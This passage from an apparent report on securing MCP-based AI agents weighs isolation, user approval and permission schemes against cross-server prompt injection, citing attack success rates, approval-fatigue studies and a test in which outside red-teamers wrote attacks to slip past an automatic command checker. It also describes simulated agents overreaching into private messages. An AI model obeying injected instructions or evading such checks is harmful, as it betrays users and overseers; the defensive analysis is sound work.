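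| Flow of data between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only with the user's approval | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| None | 8.7% | 61.8% |

A complete ban stops many legitimate tasks, such as Maloyan and Namiot's example of an agent that reads a configuration file through one server and then queries a database through another.

Requiring approval removes 61.3 − 31.7 = 29.6 points of attack success and costs 94.2 − 87.4 = 6.8 points of completion. Moving from approval to a complete ban removes another 23.0 points of attack success and costs another 25.6 points of completion. For each point of completion lost, attack success therefore falls by

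29.6 / 6.8 ≈ 4.4 points with approval, and 23.0 / 25.6 ≈ 0.9 points with the move to a ban.

By this measure approval is nearly five times as good a bargain, although the figures leave out the time people spend on approving.

A poor exchange rate can still be worth accepting if an attack would do great damage. Suppose that a share *q* of tasks meets an attack, that a successful attack costs *H*, and that a finished task is worth *V*. A restriction that lowers attack success by Δ*a* and completion by Δ*c* pays for itself if

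*q* × Δ*a* × *H* > Δ*c* × *V*.

If one task in 1,000 encounters an attack, approval is worthwhile when a successful attack costs more than the value of about 230 finished tasks. Moving to a ban is worthwhile when the loss exceeds the value of about 1,100 tasks. A fraudulent payment could easily cost the example company that much, but a misleading reply to a customer rarely would. This supports keeping strangers' e-mail out of Finance entirely and relying on approval in Correspondence.

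Attacks also succeeded more often as the number of servers grew. With one compromised server, the attack success rate was 47.8% when it was the only server, 58.4% with two servers in total, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. Two-server sessions like the example company's would therefore gain part of the benefit of isolation while still letting data flow within each session. A compromised server would also be confined to one of the three kinds of session. But boundaries between servers can't reduce the 47.8% success rate for a single server. The 8.7% under a complete ban covers only attacks that cross from one server to another.

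Maloyan and Namiot also tried a much simpler measure, adding a sentence to the model's standing instructions that told it never to pass data between servers without the user's explicit confirmation. Cross-server attack success fell from 61.3% to 47.2%, about half the reduction that enforced approval achieved. The sentence needs no upkeep, so a company might as well include it, but nearly half of the attacks still succeeded.

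### How reliable these figures are

The preprint also proposes AttestMCP, a protocol extension in which servers would present signed certificates for their capabilities, every message would carry proof of its sender, and data could pass between servers only with the user's approval. Maloyan and Namiot report that AttestMCP reduces cross-server attack success to 8.7%. They report the same figure for a complete ban on passing data between servers, but 31.7% for user approval, which is AttestMCP's default. At least one of the two AttestMCP results must therefore be wrong or come from a setting that they do not describe. They also do not explain how any cross-server attack could succeed under a complete ban.

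Other details call for caution:

- They do not say how many scenarios or tasks the comparison of the three settings used, and they give no margins of error for it.
- They cite version "v1.0" of the MCP specification, although the protocol's revisions have dates instead of version numbers.
- Without MCP, the same kind of cross-server attack succeeded only 19.7% of the time, although the tools, the planted text and the prompts were the same. If the model reads the same text in one context either way, it is unclear why MCP should triple the success rate.

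No independent group appears to have repeated the measurements. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same attack figures, so it does not independently confirm them, and it limits them to the agents and configurations studied. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) provides evidence of the underlying weakness but gives no percentages to compare with the 61.3% or the 8.7%. It found that injected instructions and trust can pass along a chain of MCP servers, and that five planted texts went through the protocol's standard software unchanged.

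*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that in security tests of MCP agents, the label given to a test condition can partly define the result. For example, if a test counts every transfer between servers as a successful attack, a ban on transfers will look effective by definition.

Maloyan and Namiot did not test attackers who adapt to AttestMCP, and newer models resist standard attacks much better than the three they used. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the attacks succeeded in an average of 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards, and in 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Anthropic model, so attacks tuned to the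 model in use might succeed more often.

These results change how much protection the company gets for each task it loses. If attacks succeed once in a thousand attempts, even perfect isolation can lower the attack success rate by only 0.1 percentage points, while the ban on legitimate transfers still blocks as many tasks as before. If 19% of attacks succeed, isolation can prevent far more of them. The company should therefore rely on the general pattern in Maloyan and Namiot, that requiring approval blocks far fewer tasks than a ban, and not on the exact ratios.

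### Counting approvals

Completion rates alone can make a protected agent look worse than it is. The FIDES tests, for instance, compared an ordinary agent that had no checks with a protected agent that finished tasks without asking anyone for approval. In practice, the ordinary agent's user would have to approve each consequential call, such as sending a message or deleting a file. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore propose counting approvals as well. Several of them helped develop FIDES.

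They define two measures. Let *v*(*i*) be the number of calls in task *i* that the policy does not permit without a person:

- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the sum of *v*(*i*) over all the tasks that the agent finishes.
- **Completion rate at *k*** is the share of all tasks that the agent finishes with *v*(*i*) ≤ *k*.

At *k* = 0, the second measure shows how much the agent can do entirely alone.

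The researchers then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that plans its calls to avoid needing approvals. In FIDES, the planning model isn't shown the policies, so it may open a hidden text unnecessarily and then need approval for every later consequential call. Prudentia shows the model which label its context has and which calls each label permits. Before opening a hidden text, the model has to give a reason and list the calls it plans to make next. It can also prompt the user to endorse the text, which keeps the context trusted.

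Suppose an e-mail contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a consequential call. The user has to approve each call separately unless they endorse the e-mail, which takes one decision. But if the user endorses it without noticing an eleventh item added by an attacker, the agent will carry out that item without asking.

The team tested four designs on AgentDojo, five times each. These are the averages with GPT-5, the newest model in the tests:

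| Design | Tasks finished with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total | Tasks finished with no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential call | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, Prudentia needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it finished, while the ordinary agent needed about three for every four. Prudentia also finished more tasks, so in this test label checks saved people work without reducing the number of tasks finished.

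The result depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8), and both finished fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. The approval count excludes unfinished tasks, so it can look low when a system leaves many tasks unfinished. FIDES finished only 56.3% of the tasks with GPT-4o, so its count probably omits some tasks that would have needed approvals.

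Planning adds to the running cost. With GPT-4o, a task cost 3.9 to 6.3 US cents with Prudentia, roughly four to ten times as much as with the ordinary agent and label checks. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost. A few cents will usually be less than the cost of the employee time needed to give an approval.

In a second test, agents had to post comments or upvote posts on simulated websites. Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent 14.6% to 61.1% of the time, depending on the model and the site. These tasks suited Prudentia unusually well, because an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

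In the AgentDojo test, the researchers assumed that people would refuse every malicious call that reached them. Maloyan and Namiot make a similar assumption for their 31.7% figure, but acknowledge that users might click "Allow" out of habit.

### How carefully people read approval requests

Evidence from 2026 suggests that many people approve requests out of habit. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, its coding agent. At one point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

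The testers had little to lose in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Its usage data are still consistent with the study's findings, since users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. But most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is expected and doesn't show how many people read them.

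Software developers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, and the share who read carefully is probably lower.

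In the same survey, however, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so people may respond better if the host asks only about actions that matter.

However, fewer approval requests do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of e-mail and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages. One group decided on each action individually and allowed 40.3% of the unnecessary ones.

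Another group first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the requests for unnecessary actions. The whole exercise took them about as long because they also had to set the rules.

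The groups were fairly small, and Yan assigned some people to the second one without randomisation. Some of the unnecessary actions also looked helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Even so, the study casts doubt on whether a company can solve the problem by letting staff write their own rules, since most staff will postpone the decision until the agent asks.

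People can also read an approval request without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do.

Approval protects less when users review requests carelessly. If only a fifth of requests received the care that Maloyan and Namiot assume, and the benefit shrank in proportion, approval would reduce attack success by about 6 points instead of 29.6. It might also prevent fewer tasks from being finished, because careless users approve legitimate transfers too, but it would lose most of its advantage over a ban.

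A second model can review calls in place of a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Apollo Research, an outside firm, then wrote attacks designed to get past the check, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Fatigue doesn't affect a model's reviews, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings. A model reviewer therefore suits the example company as an addition to fixed limits on recipients and data, which apply regardless of wording.

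Approval also requires someone to be present. Meta acknowledges that its Rule of Two will be hard to apply to some uses of agents, such as background processes, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. If the example company wants an agent to sort the mail overnight, it can let the agent write drafts but not send them.

### Upkeep

Somebody has to classify every server and keep the classes current. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers, an average of about 15 per server. If the example company's six servers are typical, they have about 90 tools. Each trust class has three fields to fill in, so the company would have to fill in 18 fields if it assigns one class per server, or about 270 if it assigns one per tool.

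The company can have a language model draft the classes and a person check them. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 read the name, description and argument schema of 100 tools it had not seen before and state what each tool could do. It named the main action correctly for 90% of them and gave exactly the same set of actions as human reviewers for 69%. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower. But Yan did not test misleading descriptions, which a hostile server could easily supply.

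The work continues after tools are first classified. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* warns that even trusted servers can silently add tools, and advises companies to review the tool list regularly. A stored fingerprint detects such a change, but an administrator still has to read the new description and decide whether to allow the tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes, which confine an agent's actions to a restricted area, safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

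Separate sessions can also require more connections. The company's three kinds of session contain two servers each, so an employee with one of each open needs six connections, as many as before. But if she works on ten customers in a morning and each customer has a separate session, Correspondence alone needs 20 connections, each with its own short-lived credential. A program can create and discard these automatically. The added running time is a bigger drawback. In the IsolateGPT tests, running time roughly doubled when several apps had to work together.

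Each new session also starts without what the agent learned in the last one. If the agent learns in a Research session that a postal strike in Norway will end on Friday, it doesn't know this in a Correspondence session when it writes to a customer in Oslo. The employee has to type it in, or the company has to build a record for it, as it did for invoices. Such a record takes time to design and maintain, so building one is worthwhile for a daily transfer but not for one that happens twice a year.

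#### Exceptions and workarounds

Suppose an employee needs a contract as a PDF before a meeting. The contract is internal and the outside firm's converter has clearance 0, so the host blocks the agent from sending it. She then opens the firm's website and uploads the contract by hand. The restriction has stopped the agent from finishing the task without keeping the contract from the firm, and the company has no record of the transfer.

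Developers already work around controls that interrupt them too often. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Companies also leave out controls. The production version of the file-transfer product that Krakauer and Schaad studied did not mask sensitive fields, because masking would have made the product less useful.

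The example company could forbid manual uploads and block the converter's website. If it does only that, employees may find another converter. It has three better options:

- It can run its own converter with clearance 1. This takes some work to install and update, but then internal documents need no exceptions.
- It can sign a contract with the outside firm on how the firm handles documents, and raise the converter's clearance to 1 if it considers the contract sufficient.
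- It can approve an exception for each document, which is reasonable if staff convert a few contracts a year but tedious if they convert several a day.

If the host's log records 40 refused conversions in a month, all for ordinary contracts, the company should install its own converter. The administrator should also ask employees whether they have stopped asking the agent and now upload their files directly, because the log doesn't record those uploads. Each exception needs an end date and an owner, because a forgotten one continues to permit a transfer after nobody needs it.

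### Coarse and fine classes

Coarse trust classes, one per server, take little work to maintain. An administrator can review 18 fields in an afternoon and remember most of them. Employees can learn that payroll data stays in Finance, but nobody will remember 270 separate entries. Administrators also have to set each server's class for the worst case, so an overlooked tool usually gets too little freedom rather than too much.

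This caution leads to unnecessary approvals and refusals. The customer records server has effect W because some of its tools change data. The host therefore asks for approval both when the agent changes a delivery address and when it records the date of the last call. If an employee sees 50 requests a day and 30 of them concern such dates, she may well be approving them without reading by the time a request to change an address appears.

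Finer permissions can remove many of these requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program between the host and its servers that offers the user more specific choices than "allow once" and "always allow". For example, if an agent wants to search a folder for prices, the user can permit searches in that folder only. ConLeash then allows later searches there without asking, but asks again if the agent tries to search the whole disk. It classifies each call by the data's source, destination and sensitivity, and by the call's effect.

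On 984 recorded sequences of calls, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). In a study with 16 people, participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit their scope, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash to the usual dialog. The study was small, and the researchers excluded malicious servers, so the results show that narrow permissions can reduce interruptions, but not how well they work against an attacker.

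The example company can combine the two approaches. It would use the coarse classes to decide which servers may share a session, because a mistake there could expose salaries or payments. Within a session, it would add finer rules only where it finds many routine approvals or refusals in the log. For example, it could let the agent record contact dates without approval, since the worst result is a wrong date that staff can correct. The employee would then see 20 requests a day instead of 50, and each would concern an outgoing message or a change that could do real harm.
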